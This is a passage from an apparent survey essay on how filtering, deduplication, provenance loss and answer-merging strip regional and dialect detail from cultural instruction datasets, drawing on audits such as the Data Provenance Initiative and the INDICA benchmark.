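The sentences differ by two words, so an embedding model could well place them above the threshold. If the developer deletes the second sentence, the dataset contains only the northern custom, and a model trained on it is more likely to give that custom as the answer for all of Vietnam.

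Nobody has counted how often this happened in CultureInstruct, but even a low rate would matter. If 2% of the removed pairs were regional variants, the rule deleted about 20,000 of them, more than all the examples about social life in the finished dataset. Comparing 200 randomly chosen removals with the examples they supposedly duplicated would give the rate to within about seven percentage points, and a larger sample would narrow the range. A developer could also stop the rule from treating examples that name different places as duplicates, which would add some useful repetition to the dataset.

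### Pruning and rare examples

Pruning may remove repetitive examples and keep unusual customs. Pham and colleagues sorted the remaining examples into a few hundred clusters of similar content and removed 10% of each according to distance from the cluster's centre. They say that the most diverse examples remain. The method comes from *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022), which developed it for images. Sorscher and colleagues discarded the pictures closest to the centres, which were nearly interchangeable, and kept the unusual ones. This let them drop about 20% of ImageNet, a large image collection, without making the trained model less accurate. Applied to cultural data, the method would remove repetitive descriptions of German Christmas markets before descriptions of an unusual local festival.

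Sorscher and colleagues found that every pruning method they tested increased the imbalance between classes of images, and they had to add a rule to keep the classes balanced. They also found that a developer with little data does better by keeping the typical examples, because a model has to learn the basics before it can make use of exceptions. That could apply to countries with only a few hundred examples.

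Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, found that average accuracy can hide the damage done by pruning. One pruning method did very well on average in an image test while removing some classes entirely. They also analysed a simple model with two classes, one tightly grouped and easy to recognise, the other spread out and harder. Removing the examples near each centre took more from the easy class, as one would hope, but accuracy on the hard class barely improved because the examples that determine the boundary between the classes lie far from both centres and were not removed. By analogy, keeping a rare example does not guarantee that a model will learn much from it.

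These results concern image classifiers, and the pruning in CultureInstruct was mild. Taking the same share from every cluster also prevents any cluster from disappearing. But one cluster will often mix examples from several countries, because 183 countries and 11 topics make about 2,000 combinations, several times the number of clusters. Keeping the outliers also preserves mistakes, since a false claim about reggae in Saint Kitts is unusual too. The similarity rule deserves more scrutiny than the pruning, if only because it removed about twenty times as many examples.

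### How much is left for each country

If the 430,000 examples were spread evenly over 183 countries, each country would have about 2,350. At 4.35% of the total, social life would have about 18,700 examples, or about 100 per country, to cover greetings, family life, dress and everything else in that topic. Pham and colleagues do not break down the total by country, and the real distribution is almost certainly uneven.

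Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) analysed 30.9 billion web documents in *FineWeb-CLaR* and used web addresses to assign a region to about a quarter of them. They found some text for every combination of region and cultural topic they examined, but some regions had more than 100 times as much as others. They counted 1.33 billion English pages associated with Britain and 546 Chichewa pages associated with Malawi.

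Suppose CultureInstruct has such a gap, with the largest country total 100 times the smallest and the totals spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Given the average of 2,350 examples per country, the country with the fewest would have roughly 110, only five of them about social life, and half of all countries would have fewer than about 1,100. The true figures could be better or worse, because the keyword and classifier filters may have narrowed or widened the gap.

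Sampling alone can leave a region with too few documents to analyze. In an earlier version of their analysis, Al Ghussin and colleagues sampled about a fiftieth of the English text, and the Caribbean fell below their minimum of 50 documents on every topic. When they used the full collection, it passed the minimum on all of them. CultureInstruct's filters kept a far smaller share of Dolma, though they selected for cultural text rather than sampling at random.

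Counting documents by language would hide some of these gaps. Al Ghussin and colleagues found that the mix of topics differed between Indian and American English pages, and between Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic pages, by far more than chance would produce. Their topic labels are rough, matching the human consensus only 22% of the time, but the differences persisted when they simulated that much error. Builders who kept the web addresses could use the team's address-based method to count documents by region easily before and after each filter. The method shows where a site appears to belong, which may not be where its author lives.

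### Local names as keywords

*CRAFT*, the earlier method for mining English web text, used a different kind of keyword, with at least 150 terms each for Singapore, the Philippines and the United States. The Singapore list contains names such as "Merlion", "Bukit Merah" and "HDB flats" (public housing). The researchers split documents into short passages and kept those with at least two terms from a region's list. A resident's complaint about the lift in an HDB flat in Bukit Merah would get through, even if it never mentioned culture or tradition.

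Local names are also an imperfect guide. One question in the Singapore set is about Kuala Lumpur, which is in Malaysia. The approach also needs people who know which names to list. At 150 terms per country, covering 183 countries would take more than 27,000 terms. The search produced 35,000 passages each for Singapore and the United States but only 25,000 for the Philippines, for which the researchers found the relevant text more scattered.

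They also tested whether a model writes better training answers when it can see the source passage. They trained two versions of a small model, one on answers written with access to the passage and one on answers ChatGPT-3.5 wrote from memory. Both versions also received general instructions, and the baseline received only those. On multiple-choice questions about Singapore, the baseline scored 62.6%, the version trained on answers from memory 64.2%, and the one trained on answers from the passage 68.3%. For the Philippines, the scores were 46.4%, 44.6% and 49.2%, so training on answers from memory was worse than using no cultural instructions. The comparison is imperfect because different models wrote the two sets of answers, but it supports giving the model the source passage when it writes answers.

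### Revising translated instructions

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MIDB*, tried to add local content to existing instructions that lacked it, rather than search for new documents. They started with Alpaca, a set of 52,000 English instructions generated by a language model. Developers often translate Alpaca by machine, but some of the translated instructions don't fit the new language. For example, a request for a poem beginning with the letter A doesn't work in Thai, which has no such letter.

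Language experts spent 485 working days revising 36,800 translated pairs in 16 languages. Of the revisions, 52.7% adapted the pairs to local culture or expression, and the rest corrected translations or improved content. Liu and colleagues then trained a model to make similar revisions, using only the 30% of pairs the experts had changed most. They applied this model to the full translated sets. To measure the effect, they trained one model on the original translations and another on the revised ones, and tested both on BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in different cultures.

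| Language | Original score | Score after revision | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 15.03 | 16.85 | 1.82 | 12.1% |
| Greek | 18.72 | 22.03 | 3.31 | 17.7% |
| Spanish | 25.00 | 28.49 | 3.49 | 14.0% |
| Indonesian | 20.62 | 25.30 | 4.68 | 22.7% |
| Korean | 18.50 | 24.19 | 5.69 | 30.8% |

The average relative gain of 19.5% amounts to only 3.8 points out of 100, and even after revision, the models answered more than 70% of the questions wrongly in every language. Still, all five scores rose, which is encouraging for a method that needs no new documents. The gains cannot be credited to local content alone, because the revising model also corrected translations and made answers fuller, and the researchers did not train a separate model on the cultural revisions only.

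Revision keeps instructions that a filter might have discarded, but it loses local detail in other ways. As with the dialogues in *CulturePark*, any local fact the revising model adds must come from its training. Revision also treats each language as one audience, so Morocco and Iraq get the same Arabic revisions. Liu and colleagues warn that such automated systems may reinforce dominant language norms or overlook dialects.

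## Recording where each example came from

Dataset builders can sometimes restore detail that filtering or rewriting has removed, but only by going back to the source, so they need a record of where each example came from. Documentation for a whole dataset is not specific enough, because it usually gives only the licence, creators and languages.

These example-level records are usually the first to go when developers merge datasets. Suppose one dataset stores a region and a date with every example, another stores the writer's age and dialect, and a third has only requests and answers. The easiest way to combine them is to keep the fields they share. If dataset $i$ has the set of fields $F_i$, the merged collection has

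$$F_1 \cap F_2 \cap F_3,$$

which here is just the request and the answer. A single dataset of bare pairs is enough to strip the records from all the others. Licences and languages are easier to keep, because a few lines of documentation can list them for the entire collection. But a user who reads that a collection covers 60 languages and 100 countries learns nothing about where a particular answer holds.

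A developer could instead keep every field and leave blanks where a dataset has no entry. The extra fields do no harm because instruction tuning ignores them. For the same reason, people may not notice that the fields are missing until someone asks where an example came from.

### What audits of existing datasets found

The Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, carried out two large audits. In the first, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Mahari, Chen and colleagues traced 1,858 datasets from 44 collections used for instruction tuning and preference training. With help from legal experts, they searched for the licence that each dataset's authors had given to the data itself, as opposed to the accompanying code. Three sites that host or list datasets, including GitHub and Hugging Face, gave no licence for about 70% of the datasets. The team reduced that share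 to about 30%. They also found that Hugging Face's label was more permissive than the authors' own licence in 27% of cases, often because someone had mistaken a licence for code for one that covered the data.

Finding out where the text came from was harder. Repackaging had often obscured the original sources, so volunteers went through about 500 academic papers. Mahari and colleagues observed that even when a dataset included languages of Africa, Asia or South America, the text and dialect almost always came from North American or European creators and websites. They add that this is difficult to measure precisely.

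The second audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), covered 3,916 datasets from 659 organisations in 67 countries. By volume, only 21% of the text had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% had a non-commercial restriction on at least one of its sources. This was often because a model from OpenAI or another company had written some of the text, and the company's terms forbid using that output to build competing models.

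The number of languages and countries rose every year, but inequality between countries had not changed significantly since 2013 in any of the three media. The team measured it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every country contributes equally and close to 1 when one country contributes nearly everything. For text, it was 0.92. Organisations in Africa and South America accounted for under 0.2% of the content in each medium, while those in North America and Europe accounted for 93% of the text.

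This finding concerns who makes datasets, not whose lives they describe. Longpre and colleagues assigned each organisation to the country of its headquarters, so a Yoruba dataset that people in Ibadan wrote for a university in Boston would count as American. The audit therefore can't show whether the amount of local content has grown.

*AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) recorded which country produced each dataset and which country it represented, for 13,462 datasets described in the main archive of language-technology papers. It identified the producing country for 98% of them, but found explicit evidence of the country represented for only 18%. Indirect evidence raised this to 26%, and the documentation for the remaining 74% gave too little information to tell. Where both were known, institutions in Nigeria had helped make only 22% of the datasets about Nigeria, while institutions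 in China had helped make 75% of those about China.

Licence records have hardly improved either. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which 75% of all datasets on Hugging Face had no recognisable licence tag. That count includes obscure datasets as well as popular ones, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2023 figure.

### One remark in four datasets

A tourist's comment, worded here for illustration, shows how records of where an example came from disappear. The comments used to build CultureBank took a similar route from TikTok into the training data for Pham and colleagues' models.

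| Stage | Text | Still on record |
|---|---|---|
| Comment under a video | "We left a tip at a small place in Kyoto and the waiter ran after us to give it back." | account, date, city, and that the writer was visiting |
| Extracted statement | People in Japan do not tip restaurant staff. | country, topic, number of similar comments |
| Generated pair | A question about tipping in Japan, with the answer that nobody does it | country |
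| Merged collection | The same pair | perhaps the name of the earlier dataset |

By the last stage, nothing shows that the writer was a visitor. A resident might have added that guests at some traditional inns do leave money for the staff.

The date is missing too. Tipping customs change slowly, but the same procedure would also process comments about bus fares or visa rules, which can change faster. Mahari and colleagues recorded when each dataset was released, but that gives only the latest date its text could have been written.

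Whether the developer may use the pair depends on the terms of the video site and of every dataset in between. Jewitt, Li and colleagues studied how often such terms are passed on by tracing 232,270 chains, each leading from a dataset to a model to an application. In 62.3% of them, at least one link had no declared licence. When a dataset's licence imposed conditions, such as non-commercial use or sharing under the same terms, the application had the same type of licence less than 7% of the time. Permissive licences, which allow almost any use, carried over to the application 95.1% of the time. The chains include only models whose developers list their training datasets, about 7% of the models on Hugging Face, and the rest may be better or worse.

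Even permissive licences normally require users to keep a notice naming the copyright holder, which may be the only remaining record of who made the data. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found both the licence text and a copyright notice in only 2.3% of the permissively labelled datasets they checked. Of the models trained on datasets that had both, 28% kept the notice.

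Finally, if the tourist deletes the comment, nobody who later uses the data will find out. Even a developer who wanted to remove the pair could not find it.

### What to record

FineWeb-CLaR, the regional analysis of web pages by Al Ghussin and colleagues, is a good model for recording uncertain information. They stored each region label with a level of confidence and the part of the web address that led to the label, such as a country ending or a "/uk/" in the path. Where an address provided no evidence, they entered a code for "unknown" instead of guessing.

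Labels with higher confidence more often matched the region a page declared for itself, with a match rate of 41% for high-confidence labels, 16% for medium and 10% for low. Pages can declare the wrong region, so these figures aren't error rates. Still, a developer who needs reliable locations should be wary of the low-confidence labels, which can be told apart from the others only because the extra field records confidence.

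The same team inventoried 277 cultural benchmarks. For each, it recorded the source paper, the date, any parent dataset, and whether people, models or both produced it, with "unclear" as an option. It marked a benchmark as derived from another only when the documentation said so.

A builder of instruction data could adapt these fields for single examples. The following would be a reasonable minimum:

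| Field | What to enter | What it lets a later user do |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | a permanent code, plus the codes of any parent examples | find every descendant of a withdrawn source |
| Source | page address or contributor code, with the retrieval date | check the original wording |
| Date of statement | when the person wrote or said it | spot outdated claims |
| Relation to place | resident, former resident, visitor or unknown | separate first-hand accounts from impressions |
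| Place | the narrowest place given, with evidence and confidence | avoid applying a local custom to a whole country |
| Language | original language and dialect, and any translation | tell native from translated text |
| Method | person, model, both or unclear | find claims that a model may have invented |
| Processing | each step, with the version of the tool | trace an error to the step that caused it |
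| Terms | licence or consent, where it appeared and when | decide whether they may use it |

A builder could also use some of these fields as tags in the training data. Most examples from one page or contributor would share the same entries, so the builder could store those entries once and link each example to them.

Such records are also easier to merge than ordinary documentation. Mahari and colleagues designed their Data Provenance Cards, structured summaries of a dataset's sources and terms, so that a developer combining two datasets could append one card to the other.

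*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, used the Initiative's records to select English or code datasets with open licences, public-domain sources and no model-generated text. Somebody who wanted text by residents of northern Ghana could select it the same way, but only if dataset builders had recorded the place and speaker for each example.

### Merging duplicates without losing their sources

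Deduplication can erase information about where text came from, even when the deleted text is redundant. If a page from Hanoi and a page from Hue describe the same custom, deleting one also deletes the evidence that the custom holds in both cities. A builder can avoid this by training on one copy and recording both pages as its sources.

Al Ghussin and colleagues did this on a small scale in their inventory. Nineteen benchmarks appeared in both of the earlier surveys they drew on, and each has a single entry that credits both surveys.

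The method takes more care to apply to instruction pairs, because near-duplicates are not identical. For example, the two sentences about Lunar New Year cakes describe square ones in the north of Vietnam and cylindrical ones in the south. If a builder kept the northern sentence and attached both pages to it, the record would wrongly list the southern page as evidence for square cakes. The builder therefore also has to keep the wording of each removed version. CultureInstruct's similarity rule removed about a million pairs. At roughly a kilobyte for each text and its record, they would take up about a gigabyte, which costs almost nothing to store.

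Keeping every source also makes it possible to count how many people made a claim, but only if the sources are independent, and often they are not. *OpenDataArena* (2025) describes post-training datasets as a dense web of derivations, called *data lineage*, with little material made from scratch. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used language models to read the documentation of 83 popular datasets and trace their sources. They found 430 datasets with 971 links between them, and recorded the type of derivation, a confidence level and the supporting evidence for each link. They reported that 46% of the examples in one dataset, open-instruct-v1, were redundant because the same earlier dataset had entered by more than one route.

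When the same cultural remark from one person appears in three collections, it can look like three people agreeing. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, found a Swahili dataset of 101,014 items whose makers had relabelled three existing collections. Counting those items as new would have roughly quadrupled the apparent amount of Swahili data in their audit.

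### Privacy, cost and false entries

Detailed records can expose the people who contributed. The Aya Dataset has only one Zulu contributor, so the language field alone is enough to single out that person's work. Adding an age, a town and a dialect might let neighbours work out who it was, which could be dangerous if the examples concern religion or sexuality. Web text raises a similar problem, since Longpre and colleagues warn that user-generated pages are especially likely to contain personal information.

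A builder can reduce the risk by publishing only broad categories, such as "resident, northern region", and keeping the contributor codes in a separate, restricted file. But this also withholds local detail from honest users. For a small community, the people described should probably decide how precise the public record is, because they bear the risk.

The effort of recording sources is a weaker objection for new data than for old. Tracing existing datasets back to their sources was "onerous", as Longpre and colleagues put it, but asking contributors as they write takes much less work. For Palm, the Arabic dataset, one short form per contributor about home region, dialect and consent would have covered nearly 400 pairs on average. For scraped pages, the builder can save the address and date automatically but will often have to enter "unknown" for the speaker.

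The most serious problem is that people and programs fill in records wrongly. Onuoha and colleagues found two datasets that other publications implied were written by native speakers, although the datasets' own papers explained that the items were machine translations from English. A developer looking for native material might have chosen them. Automatic extraction makes mistakes too. When Nwatu and colleagues had people check 400 of their early records, the checkers judged the country wrong in 187. The program had often based the country on the authors' university, the language or a passing mention.

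A false entry can do more harm than a blank one, because a developer may give extra weight to material labelled as local. Storing the evidence next to each entry makes errors easier to find. Nwatu and colleagues had saved the page and quotation behind each label. After they tightened their rules, 177 of the 187 wrong records no longer had a country marked as explicit.

Developers may also be reluctant to keep honest records, because a complete record would include any pages they had no right to copy. Mahari and colleagues think that growing copyright scrutiny discourages developers from acknowledging their sources.

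### Withdrawal and community control

Withdrawing material works poorly once others have reused it. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under a permissive licence that its makers had no right to grant. A Danish rights holders' group forced its withdrawal in 2023, but Jewitt, Li and colleagues recount that developers had already used it to train several well-known models.

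Removing an example from a dataset keeps it out of future training on that dataset but does not change existing models. Copyright law may not help contributors with those models either. In November 2025, the High Court in London ruled that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, because the model does not store them. A builder who promises contributors that they can withdraw should explain these limits, and should keep identifiers so that withdrawn examples can be left out of later versions of the data.

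Copyright also belongs to individuals or companies, but a language or a ceremony belongs to a community. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, found a way to give the community a say. In 2018, it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading sentences and collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build speech recognition software. It considers itself the guardian of the recordings rather than their owner, and its licence allows outsiders to use them only for purposes that benefit Māori.

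This arrangement protects the speakers but limits breadth, since a company assembling a general-purpose dataset can't add the recordings without permission. It also depends on good records. If somebody merged the speech into a larger collection without its terms of use, later users wouldn't know to ask for permission.

### What developers must disclose

American courts have made it more important to know how a developer obtained a text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that recent rulings separate the question of whether training on a work is lawful from whether the developer acquired the copy lawfully. Courts have so far leaned towards developers on training but not on acquisition. In a case over pirated books, a federal court held that Anthropic's training was fair use but that acquiring and keeping the pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5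 billion, and the settlement was approved in July 2026.

Disclosure laws require much less than a record of each example. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, an artist may learn from a summary where a dataset came from and when it was collected, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. The AI company xAI has challenged the law. A district court refused to block it, and the state is defending it on appeal as serving "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports. The appeals court heard the case on November 18, 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later.

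The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the official template, developers list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. A village newspaper's site would rarely make that list, so the summary would reveal little about which local sources a model had learned from.

Another California bill, AB 412, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they used. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that the information often does not exist and that developers cannot realistically obtain it. This is probably right for collections that developers have already merged several times. The argument is much weaker for datasets not yet built, because their builders can save the address, date and terms of each page as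 they collect it.

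## Merging answers that disagree

A builder who has recorded every source still has to decide what to do when people answer the same question differently. Most builders merge the answers by keeping the majority view, averaging them, or dropping the question unless enough people agree. Merging makes a dataset cleaner and easier to train on, but it can delete the differences the builder set out to collect.

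### How often five Indian regions agree

In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) collected data on everyday life in India that can be used to count what a merging rule removes. For their benchmark, INDICA, they divided the country into North, South, East, West and Central, and recruited five people from each region who had spent more than half their lives there. All 25 answered the same 611 questions in their own words, giving 15,275 answers.

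The researchers accepted an answer for a region if at least four of its five people gave it in some form. Otherwise, they entered "N/A" for that region. They counted a question as having a national answer only if all five regions had matching accepted answers.

Five regions and 611 questions gave 3,055 possible regional answers. The four-out-of-five rule accepted 1,630 of them, or 53%, and left 96 questions with no accepted answer in any region. Of the other 515 questions, 132 had an accepted answer in every region, and 52 of those had the same answer in all five. Those 52 are 39.4% of the 132 questions, but only 10% of the 515.

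A builder who wanted one answer per country might keep only those 52 questions. This would affect some subjects much more than others:

| Subject | Questions | With a national answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and transport | 53 | 12 | 22.6% |
| Education | 58 | 8 | 13.8% |
| Clothing and adornment | 59 | 8 | 13.6% |
| Communication | 47 | 6 | 12.8% |
| Interpersonal relations | 86 | 9 | 10.5% |
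| Finance | 53 | 4 | 7.5% |
| Food | 50 | 3 | 6.0% |
| Festivals and rituals | 109 | 2 | 1.8% |

Festivals and rituals make up 21% of the 515 questions but would be only 4% of the national set, while traffic would grow from 10% to 23%. Traffic rules are much the same across India, and people in all five regions answered "not allowed" to a question about tinted car windows. Festivals vary far more. When asked about games at harvest festivals, people in the South named jallikattu, in which men try to hold on to a running bull, and people in Central India named kite flying. Although every answer in the national set was correct, a model trained on it would learn something about India's traffic rules and almost nothing about its festivals.

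Of the 463 questions that the national rule would drop, 383 lack an accepted answer in at least one region, and only 80 have five accepted answers that don't all match. The 10% figure therefore does not mean that the regions differ on the other 90% of questions. When two regions both had an accepted answer, the answers matched between 60% of the time (South and East) and 68% of the time (North and Central). Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that everyday cultural knowledge in India is mainly regional, but their data support the milder claim that two regions usually share an answer and all five usually do not.

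### A gift for new parents

One INDICA question asks for the most common gift to new parents. The accepted answers were jewellery in the North, bangles in the South, clothes in both the East and the West, and jewellery and sweets in Central India. The answer for India as a whole depends on how a builder merges these:

| Merging rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Keep only what all regions share | no answer, so the question disappears |
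| Keep the exact answer that most regions gave | clothes |
| Group similar gifts, then keep the largest group | jewellery, if bangles count as jewellery |
| Keep one answer per region | four different answers for five regions |

Both majority rules are reasonable, but they select different gifts as the national answer, and neither answer mentions bangles. The result can therefore depend as much on which answers are treated as the same as on how many people must agree.

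Many builders let a language model decide whether answers agree. Madhusudan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the regional answers and then checked every comparison themselves. GPT-4o judged 88% of 2,197 pairs to be alike, but after the human review the figure was 59%. The reviewers removed 634 matches and added only two. GPT-4o's prompt counted one shared idea as agreement, while the reviewers required the whole practice to match. For example, they did not accept "silk" and "silk and cotton" as the same answer to a question about festive fabrics. A builder who used such a prompt without checking the results would record far more agreement than these reviewers did.

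### What five people can show

INDICA's own rule also discards differing answers. It replaced 1,425 of the 3,055 possible regional answers with "N/A", so a user can see that people in the region did not agree but not what they said. When four people agreed and one did not, the accepted answer left out the fifth person's view.

Five people are also too few to measure agreement well. Suppose that a share $p$ of the people in a region would give a particular answer. If the researchers chose five of them at random, the chance that at least four would give it is

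$$5p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

An answer that 80% of people in a region would give has a 74% chance of passing the rule there, and one that only half would give still has a 19% chance. To count as national, an answer has to pass in all five regions, which has only about a 22% chance of happening even if 80% of people in every region would give that answer. Some of the 383 questions with a missing regional answer therefore probably concern customs that most people across India share.

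Madhusudan and colleagues also recruited participants through Prolific, an online survey platform, rather than sampling at random, and note that this may favour people who speak English and are often online. The South alone includes five states and several major languages. The East had the fewest accepted answers, 276, which the researchers interpret as a sign of greater diversity within the region. That may be right, but another five people could have given a noticeably different total.

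Recruiting more people would help, and INDICA gives a rough idea of the cost. Each participant was paid $8 an hour to complete 41 forms, which took 20 to 67 minutes each. That comes to $110 to $370 per person, or $2,700 to $9,200 for all 25, not counting platform fees or the time spent checking answers. Recruiting twenty people per region instead of five would cost four times as much and halve the margin of error on the share of people who gave each answer.

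### What models answer for India

Madhusudan and colleagues used the accepted answers to test eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the question named the region, between 13% and 21% of the models' answers were fully correct.

This probably understates the models' knowledge. Another language model graded the answers, and its instructions allowed full marks only if an answer added nothing significant to the accepted one, so extra detail lowered the score even when it was true. The researchers examined 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that 89 had lost marks only for including too much. Across the eight models, 11% to 18% of answers were simply wrong. The merging rule also affects these scores, since a model could lose marks for mentioning the custom of the one participant who disagreed.

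In a second test, the researchers took 79 questions with at least three different regional answers and asked the models to choose one for India, without specifying a region. A model with no regional preference would choose each region's answer about 20% of the time. The models chose Central Indian answers 25% to 29% of the time and North Indian answers 22% to 26%, but Western and Eastern answers only 13% to 19%. The set of questions is small, though all eight models favoured Central and North Indian answers.

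The researchers suggest that the models learned this preference from the web, where Hindi, the main language of North and Central India, has 10 to 100 times as much text as languages such as Assamese, Odia and Kannada. They also mention Bollywood, but that explanation is weaker because its studios are in Mumbai, in West India, and the models chose West Indian answers least. Whatever the cause, a builder who lets a model settle disagreements between Indian contributors will probably get more Central and North Indian answers than the contributors gave.

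### Averages, clusters and individual respondents

Averaging survey answers is a very compact way to merge them. For CultureLLM, Li and colleagues needed one answer per culture to each of 50 survey questions. They defined nine cultures by language and, where several countries shared a language, averaged the answers from representative countries. Jordan and Iraq represented Arabic culture, and Mexico and Argentina represented Spanish culture. They then paired each answer with about ten rewordings of its question, so the model learned the same answer for a culture however the question was worded.

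An average may describe hardly anyone. Suppose a survey has a scale from 1 for "strongly agree" to 4 for "strongly disagree". If half the people in a country choose 1 and half choose 4, the average is 2.5. It is also 2.5 in a country where half choose 2 and half choose 3, although people there disagree with each other much less. Both countries would get the same training answer. Averaging across Jordan and Iraq can hide differences between the two countries in the same way.

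Training one model with this method cost about $6, and a survey with a representative sample is a better guide to national opinion than online posts. However, *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) found that relying on survey data alone can make a model portray different cultures more uniformly.

Shi and colleagues tried to keep some of the disagreement when they merged social media comments for CultureBank. A language model turned each comment into a structured record and marked the behaviour it described as 1 if the comment presented it as normal or 0 if not. An optional step rewrote negative statements as positive ones and flipped the number, so that "Japanese people do not tip" and "Japanese people tip" could be grouped together. The team then clustered similar records from the same cultural group and discarded clusters with fewer than five records. Another model summarised each remaining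 cluster as a single entry, and the researchers averaged the 1s and 0s to get its agreement level.

Some entries keep local detail well. One records that people in Argentina's northern regions, including Jujuy and Salta, like spicy food, and it has an agreement level of 0.7. Another, on tipping in Australia, has a level of 0.5, which shows users that the comments were evenly divided.

The summaries lose more because the prompt told the model to include "only the dominating opinion" when comments conflicted, so the agreement level is often the only sign of a minority view. The entry on prices in South Africa states that people are frustrated at having to calculate prices and taxes, but its agreement level is only 0.1. A builder who turned that sentence into a training pair without the number would make a view that few comments supported look typical. A low level is also ambiguous because the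 prompt for marking comments defined 0 as "taboo", so it could mean that people disapprove of a behaviour, even if many do it.

In one of their tests, Shi and colleagues treated every agreement level above 0.5 as "yes" and every other level, including an even split, as "no".

The minimum of five comments protects the dataset from isolated mistakes, but it favours groups who post often in English. A custom that appears in only four comments is lost, however common it is in daily life. The clusters are also rough, with an average silhouette score of 0.14, where scores near 1 indicate well-separated clusters and scores near 0 indicate overlapping ones.

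*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) keeps individual people's answers separate. It uses 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in a large international values survey, selected to match the national population by sex, age and education. Language models used each person's answers to write preference-training examples, each with a request, a response that fits the person's values and one that doesn't. The dataset has about 500,000 examples. If two Brazilians disagree about whether family matters more than work, it can contain examples that favour each view.

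To check whether this variety had survived the rewriting, the researchers measured how far apart people from the same country were in the survey and in the generated examples. The two patterns differed by only about 5% of the average distance. This is encouraging, but the researchers normalised the distances, so the check might not reveal whether differences shrank overall. It also doesn't show that the people who disagreed in the survey still disagree about the same things in the generated text.

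Keeping disagreement in the data does not ensure that the trained model will reflect it. Agarwal and colleagues trained separate models for five countries and compared each with its country's average, so they did not test whether the models had learned the differences within a country. Even between countries, the models retained only about 18% of the differences.

Storing each view as a separate example also means that a user who asks once sees only one view, even if the model learns to give each view as often as it appears in the data. If the developer sets the model to choose the most probable answer, every user gets the majority view. A dataset builder can avoid this by writing answers that describe the disagreement. An answer about gifts for new parents could mention jewellery in the north, bangles in the south, and clothes in the east and west. It would be longer than "clothes", but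 much more useful to someone visiting a family in Chennai, in the south.

Keeping individual views also means keeping objectionable ones. If a survey respondent thought bribery was justifiable, PLURAL includes examples that argue for it. Developers may have good reasons to leave such examples out of training, but the remaining data will no longer show the full range of opinion in the country.

### Standard spelling and standard English

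Builders also merge different wordings, which is sometimes necessary. The INDICA researchers told GPT-4o to treat "Raksha Bandhan", "Rakshabandhan" and "rakhi" as the same festival. Otherwise, spelling differences would have looked like cultural ones. They also told it not to match Pongal with Lohri. Both are harvest festivals, but Pongal is celebrated in the South and Lohri in the North, so replacing both names with "harvest festival" would remove the regional detail.

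Language models often change wording much more than people do when they rewrite text. In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) asked people and models to copyedit a note "to reflect proper grammar". The note contained expressions from the Pittsburgh area, such as "yinz", the plural "you". People kept them 76% of the time, and Llama 3.1 kept them 6% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never kept them, but three other models did at least 70% of the time. The test used a single note and models from 2024, which their developers have since replaced.

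More recent studies have found similar effects. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) asked five small open models to make texts more professional and grammatically correct. Many of the texts were in Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English. The models removed 53% of the local expressions on the researchers' list. They removed 37% of distinctive vocabulary but 72% of politeness markers, such as "Respected sir", which help show how the writer and reader are related. When the researchers asked the models to preserve cultural voice and regional expressions, the average removal rate fell by 29%.

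Larger models also standardise style. Van Nuenen (2026), in *Voice Under Revision*, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. All three used fewer contractions and first-person pronouns, and longer and more varied words, even when the prompt asked only for a rewrite. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced these changes by about a third. The study measured style, not dialect, but a builder who uses such a model to polish local contributions should expect them to sound more alike. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models replaced much more of a writer's vocabulary than people did when revising their own essays.

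*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that, after a passage in African American English, all six open-weight models in the study assigned a higher probability to a continuation in standard American English than to one in the same dialect. Results varied more when the researchers asked the models to choose between the two. Gemma 3 chose the matching dialect 63% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 showed almost no preference.

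Dialect can also disappear during deduplication. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) compared tweets in African American English with versions people had rewritten in standard American English. The pairs had an average similarity of 0.92, above the 0.90 limit at which CultureInstruct's builders removed near-duplicates, although the two projects measured similarity with different models. Yang also calculated how training on each version of a reasoning problem would change a model. The changes from the two versions were less alike than those from two unrelated documents in standard English. A dialect version that looks like a duplicate may therefore train the model differently.

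Models sometimes impose the wrong standard as well. *DialectLLM* (2026) reports that one model changed "eggplant" to "aubergine" for Australian readers, although Australians use "eggplant". Models also often used British spellings for Philippine English, which follows American spelling.

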